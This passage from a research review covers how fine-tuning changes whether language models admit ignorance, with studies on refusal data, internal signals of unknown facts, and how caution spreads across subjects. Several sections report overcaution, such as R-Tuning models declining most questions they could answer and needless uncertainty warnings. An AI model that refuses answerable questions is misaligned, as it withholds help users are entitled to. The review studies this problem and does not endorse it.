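Another way to preserve abstention is to include refusals in the training data. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught models about invented events of the 2030s, such as typhoons and a football World Cup. The models first trained on invented news articles, then on pairs of replies, learning to prefer the better one. If the data couldn't answer a question, the better reply was a refusal.

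The researchers tested abstention by asking the model about events the training never mentioned and about details too specific to know, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. In an experiment with 150 new facts, they raised the share of refusal examples from 10% to 50%. Abstention rose by nearly 53%, and accuracy on questions about the new events fell by 6.2%. Some loss of accuracy is expected if the extra refusals raise the level of confidence at which the model answers.

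The order of the examples had an even larger effect. When the researchers alternated between their event data and a general set of preferred replies at every training step, the model declined only 3% of the unanswerable questions. Switching every 100 steps raised this to 83%, although accuracy on the new events fell from 90% to 78%. A model's abstention therefore can't depend only on how many refusals it was trained on. The researchers suspect that mixing at every step diluted the refusal examples.

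Whether a model still admits ignorance also depends on more than the number of new facts it learns. After training on the event data alone, Llama declined 70% of the unanswerable questions with 150 new facts and 84% with 1,536. The researchers attribute the higher figure to the additional refusal examples in the larger set.

### New facts or constant answers?

Shen and colleagues trained models on facts the models didn't know, and every question in the training sets had a direct answer. Either feature could reduce abstention. A model may learn to answer without knowledge, as Schulman warned. It may also learn a simpler rule, that questions in this setting always get an answer, which it could learn just as well from familiar facts.

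A researcher could separate these explanations by taking a model that already declines unanswerable questions, fine-tuning it only on facts it knows, in the same short form, and counting its refusals. No published study appears to have done this. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on known facts did little harm to recall. Zucchet and colleagues found that further training on rarely seen people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss caused by training on new people, but neither group measured abstention.

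*Evidence for constant answering.* Pletenev and colleagues' results come closest to the missing control. The model trained on one new fact declined 758 questions, while the model trained on one new fact plus ten it already knew declined none. The ten added examples taught it nothing new, but they showed it ten more questions with answers. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the difference. However, the added examples also increased recall loss from five facts to 153, so they may simply have disturbed the model more.

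Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also tested this by changing the answers in the training data while keeping the questions fixed. Using four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they estimated which training examples most affected abstention, then rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data. The models abstained more when the new responses were refusals and less when they were direct answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. The test questions were mainly ones that nobody can answer, such as when AI will take over the world, so the results may not apply to questions that people can answer but the model can't.

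Models can also abstain less often after training that isn't meant to add facts. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on 20 sets of questions, reports that fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning made them worse at abstaining, even as their answers became more accurate.

A model may stop admitting ignorance even without training on short answers. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama only on the news articles, without any questions, its abstention fell from 83% to 1.4%. The percentages match a test of 70 questions, so it probably declined just one after training. The model can't have learned from these articles that every question gets a short answer. But the articles also contained no refusals, and training on plain text may weaken a chat model's habits in general. The researchers did not try the natural control, which would be training on articles about familiar events.

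*Evidence that unfamiliar content matters.* In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of unfamiliar content. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no chat training, and a set of ordinary requests with long answers. They split each answer into separate claims and tested which ones the model could recall. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims the answers kept.

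After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects.

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies declined | Other subjects declined | Biography claims supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39% |

All three models saw 302 refusals, so the number of refusals can't explain this. The likely reason is that refusals matched missing knowledge only in the first set. The researchers' rewriting method removes unknown claims from an answer and produces a refusal when too little remains. In the other two sets, the model also saw confident answers built on claims it could not recall, so missing knowledge no longer predicted a refusal. Kang and colleagues' random labels also removed this connection between missing knowledge and refusal.

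Most of the drop came between the first and second rows, so a mixture of known and unknown claims did nearly as much harm as unknown claims alone. This again looks more like a change of general policy than damage that accumulates fact by fact. The comparison is imperfect because answers in the first set also averaged more claims, 16.5 compared with 12.6 in the last.

The experiment shows that unfamiliar content can reduce abstention when the training data includes refusals. It doesn't settle what happened to Shen and colleagues' models, whose ordinary training data had none. A model can fit every example in such data by always answering, so it doesn't need to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

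Another result suggests that a model's caution may depend on the type of question. Becker and colleagues also trained the same base model on the original, unedited answers. It declined to write only 4 of the 500 biographies, although just 36% of the claims in the others had support. But it declined 44% of questions about invented concepts and 57% of those built on a false premise.

A single threshold could still produce this pattern if an invented word gives a much weaker signal than the name of an obscure real person. In that case, full fine-tuning must have either lowered the threshold a long way or changed the signal itself, because Shen and colleagues' models stopped abstaining even on questions that contained words like "ftszeqohwq" and "imaginary".

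## Is the internal sense of ignorance erased or ignored?

A model that has stopped abstaining can still carry an internal signal that separates questions it can answer from questions it can't. Researchers have found such a signal after fine-tuning on real questions. The evidence is less clear for training on invented facts, which can end abstention entirely. If the signal survives, fine-tuning has changed only how the model uses it, and one adjustment might restore abstention on every subject. If training has erased the signal, the model must relearn which facts it lacks.

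### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Part of the signal depends on whether the model recognizes a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The activity *x* is then approximately

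*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

where *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *a*₁ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant.

The researchers asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature they calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

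and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. The best features came from the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart was active on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers added the features' directions to the activations of Gemma's chat version. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player.

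These additions were about twice as large as the activity itself, so they show more about what the features can do than about what they normally do. In a more telling test, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma without chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently taught the model to use a signal it already had. Later fine-tuning could therefore stop the model from declining to answer while leaving that signal intact.

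The features also affect recall. Boosting the unknown-name feature made later parts of the network attend less to a name, even a well-known one. Ghosal and colleagues' shortcut also works by reducing attention to names. If fine-tuning disturbed the recognition features, it might damage both recall and abstention, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test this by training their models on new facts.

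### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. An online review of the paper describes a circuit in which the model refuses by default, as if every name were unfamiliar. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which inhibit the refusal, and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, nothing inhibits the refusal.

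The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. In the review's example, the name of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal anyway. The mechanism implies four cases.

| Name | Requested fact | Default refusal | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | stored | switched off | right answer |
| familiar | missing | switched off | invented answer |
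| unfamiliar | missing | stays on | admits ignorance |
| unfamiliar | stored | stays on | declines needlessly |

Recognizing a name is therefore only a rough guide to knowing a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a second kind of feature that is more closely related to whether the model knows the answer. They found it at the end of the prompt in an earlier Gemma chat model. It was also active on ordinary text, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Among questions the model chose to answer, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

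Fine-tuning could break the circuit in at least two ways. Training only on answers might weaken the default refusal for every name, as the trait account suggests. Or training on many new names might make the known-name features respond to unfamiliar ones, which would fit Zucchet and colleagues' suggestion that an unfamiliar name can retrieve facts stored under similar names. Either way, the model would answer questions about people it has never encountered, so its replies alone would not show which part had failed.

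### From confidence to a decision

Recognition features concern names, but a model must also turn its confidence in an answer into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues based their two-stage account on four-phase experiments that used 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form.

The first phase measured confidence on questions with four possible answers, and the second added the option to decline. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

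The models differed greatly in how much confidence they needed to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, while Google's Gemma 3 27B reached that point at 38.6%. The chance of declining fell gradually as confidence rose. On a question of average difficulty, Gemma's fitted curve gives about a 60% chance of declining at 30% confidence and 23% at 60% confidence.

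The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma. The researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the model's average activity on the low-confidence questions from its average activity on the high-confidence ones, which gave a direction for confidence. Adding this direction, or its reverse, changed the activity by at most 6% of its usual size, a much gentler intervention than the one in Gemma 2.

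Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which means that about half of the extra answers were right. When pushed toward low confidence, the model therefore declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This split is somewhat uncertain because they chose the two groups of questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. The direction may therefore include some preference for or against declining, as well as confidence in the answer.

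In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to decline if their confidence was below a stated level, from 0 to 100%. They declined more as this level rose, and the confidence measured in the first phase still predicted which questions they declined. But they did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, GPT-4o declined half the time at a stated level of only 46%, and Gemma did so at about 53%.

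If a sentence in the prompt can move the threshold this far, brief fine-tuning might too. But steering changed Gemma's behavior mainly by changing its confidence, so fine-tuning could also raise confidence without changing the threshold.

### Probes that still work after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal signal of ignorance in a model that had already become worse at abstaining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model's honesty, which they define as both recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing them faithfully, fell substantially.

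Shi and colleagues then trained the model on examples that included "I don't know" answers. Its honesty score largely recovered within 60 steps. They took this quick recovery as a sign that the model still recognized what it didn't know and had only stopped expressing it.

The probes are more direct evidence. The researchers trained them on the original model's activity, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned model, where they still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. The signal that distinguishes the two kinds of question had therefore survived fine-tuning, along roughly the same directions.

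However, the researchers measured this separation by AUROC, which shows only that fine-tuning preserved the ranking of the questions, not whether it lowered the threshold or raised every score.

The questions came from FalseQA, which tests whether a model can identify false premises. A probe trained and tested on such questions may detect that a premise conflicts with information stored in the model, rather than that a fact is missing.

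### Restoring a fifth of the weights

If fine-tuning damaged only the expression of ignorance, it might be enough to repair the parts of the model that control expression. Shi and colleagues first estimated how important each neuron was for honesty and for HotpotQA. Their measure, *s*, is the average squared gradient, which is large if small changes to the neuron's weights strongly affect performance. They ranked neurons by

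priority = *s*(honesty) × log(*s*(honesty) ÷ *s*(task))

With natural logarithms, a neuron that scores 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of about 5.5. A neuron that scores 4 for both has a priority of 0, because restoring it could damage the new skill.

The researchers selected the top half of the neurons in each layer, then kept only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had changed them most. They restored the selected neurons, about 20% of the model's weights, to their values before fine-tuning. They then corrected for the mismatch between the restored neurons and those that still had their new values. The procedure needed only 256 examples and no further training.

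They report this recovered 33.25% of the compromised honesty across their experiments, but they do not define the percentage in their abstract. The scores after fine-tuning on HotpotQA are easier to interpret. The F1 score below combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions refused minus the percentage of answerable questions refused.

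| Test | F1, fine-tuned | F1, repaired | Refusal gap, fine-tuned | Refusal gap, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (false premises) | 56.5 | 68.3 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| NEC (nonexistent concepts) | 35.5 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ (refusal-inducing questions) | 32.4 | 71.7 | 17.1 | 38.0 |
| KUQ (known and unknown questions) | 68.5 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 69.4 | 51.1 | 59.8 |

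The average F1 score rose from 52.0 to 72.8, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%. But a model can raise its F1 score by refusing too much. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 score of 67.

This matters most for FalseQA, where the F1 score rose although the refusal gap narrowed. If that test contains equal numbers of false-premise and answerable questions, the scores imply that the repaired model refused more of both, with refusals rising from about 50% to 89% on false-premise questions and from about 27% to 71% on answerable ones.

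Retraining on "I don't know" examples had a similar effect. In the main comparison, it raised the FalseQA score to 68.6 while the gap narrowed to 20.9 points. The rapid recovery therefore shows that a model's willingness to answer is easy to change, as the trait account predicts, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can still tell which questions to decline.

The repair did better on the other four tests, where the gap widened. To find out which part of the procedure mattered, the researchers also restored randomly chosen neurons and left out the correction. The next table shows averages over the five tests.

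| Neurons restored | Correction | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| random | no | 54.2 | 23.0 |
| selected | no | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| random | yes | 65.4 | 36.3 |
| selected | yes | 72.8 | 42.6 |

The correction pulls the model's activity on honesty examples back toward that of the original model. Choosing the right neurons clearly helped, but random neurons with the correction did about as well as selected neurons without it, so the selected neurons can't be the only place where the model controls its refusals.

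### Plots in which the separation disappears

Shen and colleagues reached a different conclusion by plotting the activity of Llama3-8B-Instruct. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the model's activity varied most across their 187 questions about fictitious things. They then plotted its activity along these directions for well-known facts, contracts between invented companies and facts about invented authors.

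Before fine-tuning, the well-known facts were separate from both the invented contracts and the invented authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three sets overlapped. The invented authors overlapped with the known facts even though the model had learned nothing about them, whereas the contracts might be expected to move toward the known facts because the model had learned them. LoRA also reduced the separation, while SEAT kept the invented authors distinct.

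Shen and colleagues support their interpretation with an inequality. In simplified form, it is

change in abstention ≤ constant × average movement of final-layer activity on unanswerable questions

A large loss of abstention therefore requires a large movement in activity. The reverse does not hold, because activity can move a long way without losing information. For example, if fine-tuning added the same list of numbers to the activity for every question, the distances between questions would not change.

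### How both findings can hold

A plot of a few directions can miss a distinction that a probe detects. Suppose activity varies by 10 units along each of the two directions in a plot. Along a third direction, known questions lie near 0.5 and unknown ones near −0.5, with little variation within each group. The plot would show one mixed cloud, but a probe using the third direction could separate the groups almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues make it more likely that their plot misses such a distinction by choosing its directions from fictitious questions alone, because those directions describe how fictitious questions differ from one another.

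Their plots are still evidence of a change, because the same method showed a clear separation before fine-tuning. The signal may have shrunk or moved to other directions. To show that fine-tuning had erased it, the researchers would need to train a new probe on the fine-tuned model and find that it fails.

The choice of layer may also matter. Shen and colleagues' main plots show activity in the last layer, just before the model produces its first word. The original model often began its refusals with "I apologize" or "I'm not aware", so activity there had to differ from activity before an ordinary answer. Once the fine-tuned model began every reply with an answer, that difference would shrink, even if activity in the middle layers still differed between familiar and unfamiliar names. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Shi and colleagues' probes worked at every layer.

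A model can detect the false assumption in a question about how many eggs a whale lays because it knows that whales are mammals. A question about the delivery address in an unfamiliar contract contains no false assumption, so the model can only detect that it has nothing stored about the companies. Fine-tuning on contracts could damage this second ability and spare the first. Becker and colleagues' model declined many questions built on false premises but very few requests for biographies, which suggests that the two abilities can differ widely.

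The training also differed in how much it reduced abstention. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model still refused far more unanswerable than answerable questions, with a gap of about 50 points on two of the tests, while Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models refused none of their unanswerable questions. Even if the internal signal survives when a model abstains less often, it may not survive when the model stops abstaining altogether.

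Even in an unmodified model, the boundary between known and unknown is less clear than Shen and colleagues' plots suggest, because they compared famous facts with obvious inventions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary trivia questions, sorted by whether the model answered them correctly. A probe separated many of the questions cleanly, but the two groups overlapped in a "gray zone" near its decision boundary. The model probably answered some of the questions there correctly by luck, while others concerned facts it had learned but failed to produce.

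An and colleagues then taught Llama3-8B-Instruct to abstain using only the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary. On a scale that combines helpfulness and truthfulness, the model scored 77.1 on trivia questions, compared with 74.4 for a method that sorted questions by correctness alone. On the harder SimpleQA questions, it scored 30.7, compared with 25.4. This modest improvement suggests that the signal is most useful at the extremes. Fine-tuning might therefore damage it first for barely known facts, and a test on famous names and invented companies could miss the loss.

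### What survival or erasure would mean

If fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signal of ignorance intact but lowers its threshold for answering, that would support the trait account of guessing. The model would still distinguish the facts it has from those it lacks, but this single change would make it answer in both cases. Brief training on refusals in one subject should then do more than raise refusals in other subjects. It should also widen the gap between the refusal rates for facts the model lacks and facts it has.

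An erased signal would be harder to repair than one the model ignores, but erasure alone would not support either account. If the signal disappeared only for names resembling those in the new facts, the likely cause would be interference between memories, as the per-fact account holds. If it disappeared for players, songs and cities after training on contracts alone, fine-tuning must have damaged something the model uses to recognize all these names.

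A researcher could tell these outcomes apart using Ferrando and colleagues' features, by measuring the separation scores for each kind of name before and after fine-tuning the model on invented contracts. If the scores stayed the same but the model no longer declined to answer, that would show that it still recognizes unfamiliar names and answers anyway. The researcher should also train new features on the fine-tuned model, in case the old ones fail only because the model now represents the signal differently.

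## Does training for caution in one area spread to others?

Training a model to be cautious in one area often makes it more cautious in others, but it doesn't reliably make the model better at telling which of its answers are right. The trait account predicts that caution will spread.

A model can decline more questions because its threshold for answering has risen or because it has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it would get 60 of 100 trivia questions right, and after training on medical questions it declines half of the 60 and half of the other 40. Only its threshold has moved, and it has lost 30 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. If it instead declines 3 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, it is clearly telling right answers from wrong ones, but it may have been equally able to do so before the training, when its threshold was too low for that ability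 to affect which questions it declined.

### Ten steps on one arithmetic problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question gives the price per minute after the first 16 minutes but leaves out the price before that. Qwen3-4B often notices gaps like this in its written reasoning, then makes up the missing number and answers anyway.

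The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, gets an instruction to answer if the question contains enough information and to abstain if it doesn't. The student gets only the question. At each training step the student writes 32 attempts, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token along the way. Training reduces

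loss = average over tokens of Σ *p*(student) × ln(*p*(student) ÷ *p*(teacher))

where the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose that at some point the student gives 80% to a token that begins a guess and 20% to one that begins an admission, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. The loss there is 0.53. If the student moves to 40% and 60%, it falls to 0.02. The student never sees a correct answer or a label saying that the problem is unanswerable.

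The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on 744 test questions, 404 of them unanswerable.

| Training | Unanswerable, correctly declined | Answerable, answered correctly | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| none, but instruction added to each question | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,120 problems of both kinds | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
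| payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| payphone problem with the price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

Ten training steps on the payphone problem produced about 158 more correct abstentions and about 12 fewer right answers. Training on this one problem worked better than training on the larger sets, partly because the student was trained on it 320 times and on each problem in those sets only once. The student also abstained more often than the instructed teacher model it was trained to match, so it did not simply copy the teacher's level of caution.

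The effect spread to subjects far from arithmetic. On unanswerable graduate-level science questions, abstention nearly tripled, to 72.5%. On a history test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model scored 74.4%, compared with 52.6% after training on the version of the problem with the price restored. The training problem didn't need to contain arithmetic. Five short prompts without numbers, such as one asking which option had been chosen under an unstated rule, raised correct abstention to 77% on average.

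Restoring the missing price eliminated the gain, which suggests that the missing information caused the gain. But training on another solvable problem, about picking apples, raised correct abstention to 60.9%, a gain about a third as large as the payphone problem's. Li and Gu count this as a failure to transfer. It could also mean that a teacher allowed to abstain makes the student slightly more cautious even when nothing is missing.

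Caution training seems to have mostly changed the model's threshold for declining to answer. A probe trained on the original model's activity separated solvable from unsolvable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957 before caution training and 0.955 after it. The model's written reasoning also suggests a change in threshold. Before training, the model noted that something was wrong with 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions but still answered 135 of those. Afterwards, it noted a problem with 356 and answered only 16 of those. The model's activity already separated the two kinds of problem well, as it did in the models Shi and colleagues probed after fine-tuning, so the model could become much more cautious while losing few right answers.

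However, a question with a missing premise differs from one the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A careful reader can see that the payphone question lacks a price, but the question about Kevin Farrell's announcement is complete. Li and Gu report that longer training gradually made models abstain needlessly more often on hard science questions, where a gap in knowledge can resemble a missing premise. Their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached an overall score of 80.4% after four steps and fell to 73.1% after ten.

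The method also requires a model that already responds to the instruction to abstain. Li and Gu did not try it on models that had stopped abstaining after learning new facts, such as those Shen and colleagues trained on invented contracts. Doing so would directly test whether training for caution about arithmetic restores caution about companies.

### When caution spreads too far

An older method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023), deals with facts the model doesn't know. It first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then adds an expression of uncertainty to the answers to those questions. Some later versions, including the one in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), replace the answer with a refusal such as "I don't know".

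Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to refuse carried over to other tasks, and called it a "meta-skill". They also reported better calibration. The training labels have to depend on what the model itself knows. Kang and colleagues found, using random labels, that a model otherwise learns to abstain regardless of what it knows.

A later comparison suggests that the training largely carried over as a higher threshold for answering. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to Llama3-8B-Instruct using Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA and from 65.3% to 14.6% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On Pararel it fell only from 48.8% to 40.5%.

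An and Xu's own method, FiSCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It gets a reward for marking an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten have the same meaning, and "unsure" otherwise. It also gets a reward for correct answers. Without this second reward, the model learned to give low-confidence wrong answers and mark nearly everything "unsure".

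The table shows the estimated rate at which each model abstained on questions that the original model had answered correctly ("known") and incorrectly ("unknown"). Both models were trained only on Pararel.

| Test | R-Tuning, known | R-Tuning, unknown | FiSCoRe, known | FiSCoRe, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 73% | 5% | 50% |
| Natural Questions | 56% | 75% | 34% | 68% |
| SciQ | 71% | 81% | 14% | 46% |

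These figures are calculated from the published scores, assuming that nearly all of a trained model's right answers were to known questions. By the same calculation, R-Tuning declined 14% of known questions and 75% of unknown ones on Pararel itself. It therefore kept declining unknown questions on new tests, but it also began to decline most of the questions it knew. FiSCoRe declined fewer unknown questions, but the gap between its rates for unknown and known questions was larger.

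Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the difference. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 24.0% after SE-Tuning, a supervised method that labels questions by how much the model's sampled answers vary, and 47.3% after a reinforcement-learning version with the same training data.

*A graded successor.* R-Tuning sorts questions into just two groups, although knowledge is a matter of degree. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead gives each question a knowledge score, the fraction of five sampled answers that are correct. It then weights each example by

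weight = (5 × score + 1) ÷ 6

A fact that the model gets right every time has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. For facts it never gets right, the researchers also add an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer. The model therefore still learns from unfamiliar facts when to express uncertainty, but these facts affect the rest of its behavior less.

The method greatly reduced needless warnings. The table shows how often Llama 3.2-3B added the marker to a correct answer. The researchers trained separate models on the first three sets and used the last two only for testing.

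| Test | R-Tuning | Knowledge-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 50% | 11% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 75% | 22% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 44% | 4% |
| RefuNQ (not in training) | 73% | 20% |
| SelfAware (not in training) | 71% | 17% |

Some of this improvement comes from lower caution. The published scores imply that, on MedQA, R-Tuning marked about 90% of wrong answers and the knowledge-weighted model about 51%. But the gap between the marking rates for wrong and right answers grew from about 14 points to 29, so discrimination seems to have improved somewhat too. On RefuNQ, the knowledge-weighted model marked about 55% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, much as it did on MedQA, so in this case both the level of caution and its link to knowledge carried over.

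### Confidence across subjects

A model's abstention rate depends on both its threshold for answering and how well it distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones (discrimination), but stated confidence lets researchers measure the two separately. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state a confidence with each answer.

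To set the training targets, the researchers sampled several of the model's answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then converted this agreement into a probability of being right. For example, if answers with 80% agreement were correct only 60% of the time, the target was about 60%. The model also learned to give its own most common answer, right or wrong, so the training taught it almost no new facts.

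The researchers also trained models on a comparison task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. All the training questions came from academic exams, school mathematics and trivia. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini rated its confidence on three sets it had not trained on. Higher AUROC and lower calibration error are better.

| Test and measure | Before | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
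|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Common misconceptions, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine, calibration error | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law, calibration error | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training to rate confidence improved discrimination in all three new subjects. Because accuracy hardly changed, the model can't have improved just by knowing more of the answers. This is the clearest case of discrimination spreading, though the gains were modest. They were larger on new questions from the training subjects. In mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Calibration carried over less consistently, improving in medicine and law but getting worse on common misconceptions.

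A further experiment shows that training can change a model's level of confidence without changing how well that confidence ranks its answers. The researchers left out the conversion step and trained the model to state its raw agreement. On new questions from the training subjects, AUROC, which measures this ranking, stayed about the same. But the model was far too confident, and its calibration error rose from 0.05 to 0.31 on academic exams and from 0.04 to 0.37 on mathematics.

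These results come from training on three varied subjects, so the training was not very narrow. When Steyvers and colleagues trained models to compare questions from only one subject, performance on the other training subjects improved little or not at all, and sometimes declined. Caution that depends on a model judging its own answers may need broader training to spread well than caution that depends on noticing a missing price.

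### From rating to comparing

Improvements in one task did not reliably carry over to the other, even though a model that can rate its confidence in each of two answers has the information it needs to compare them. As the table shows, training on comparisons slightly reduced discrimination in the ratings for two of the three new subjects and left the third unchanged. Training on ratings did not improve comparisons either. The model chose the question with more agreement among its own sampled answers about as often as before, or slightly less often.

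Joint training gave GPT-4.1-mini better ratings in all three new subjects than training on ratings alone. It also raised the model's average comparison score to 0.73, from 0.67 with training on comparisons alone. For Llama, joint training improved the ratings but reduced the comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing confidence as separate routines, not as two uses of one underlying signal. This counts against a simple trait that improves as a whole. But both tasks could still draw on a shared signal if each needs its own way of reading and reporting it. The benefits of joint training are consistent with this, and the experiment didn't measure the signal directly.

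### A predictor that did not travel

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) provides stronger evidence against one universal measure of confidence. Using the internal activity of five open models, Kale first trained a probe to estimate whether an answer was right from activity after the model had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor to match these estimates using only activity from before the answer. Kale did not fine-tune any language model, so the experiment tests whether the same internal pattern means "likely to be right" in different domains.

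The predictors worked on new question sets within the same domain. With 500 training examples, their average calibration error was about 0.27, compared with 0.31 for a probe trained directly on whether answers were right. Both methods did much worse when trained on one domain and tested on another, among factual recall, logic and mathematics.

| Training examples | Error across domains, direct probe | Error across domains, new predictor |
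|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.567 | 0.603 |
| 100 | 0.601 | 0.587 |
| 300 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| 500 | 0.601 | 0.561 |

More training did not steadily reduce the error, and neither method was consistently better. Kale concludes that the predictors had not found a universal representation of confidence.

Because Kale selected questions so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, a predictor that always gave 50% would have an error of at most about 0.15. Errors near 0.6 therefore mean that the predictors gave extreme estimates in the new domain. They may have failed only because activity there was shifted as a whole, which would throw off their confidence but could leave the ranking of answers intact. The cross-domain results include only calibration error, so they can't rule this out. A model can rank answers well despite poor calibration, since Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model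 ranked arithmetic questions well even though its confidence was often poorly calibrated on new tasks.

Kale's result is therefore solid evidence that a confidence scale learned in one domain can fail in another, but weaker evidence about discrimination. It doesn't contradict Li and Gu's successful transfer from arithmetic to history. Their model had to detect that a question lacked information, while Kale's predictors had to estimate whether an answer would be right, which may depend on different things in a proof than in a trivia question.

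### Giving a less specific answer

A model that abstains when it is unsure of a detail withholds what it does know. For example, it may be unsure of the day Einstein was born but still know that the year was 1879. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to give broader answers like this when they were unsure of the details.

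For questions about when and where well-known people were born and died, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and trained the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 supported. If the samples agreed on the year but not the day, the model learned to give the year. If they shared no value at any level, it learned to say "I don't know". The researchers also added other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, and for these they chose the most specific answer that the model could pick out from 20 wrong alternatives.

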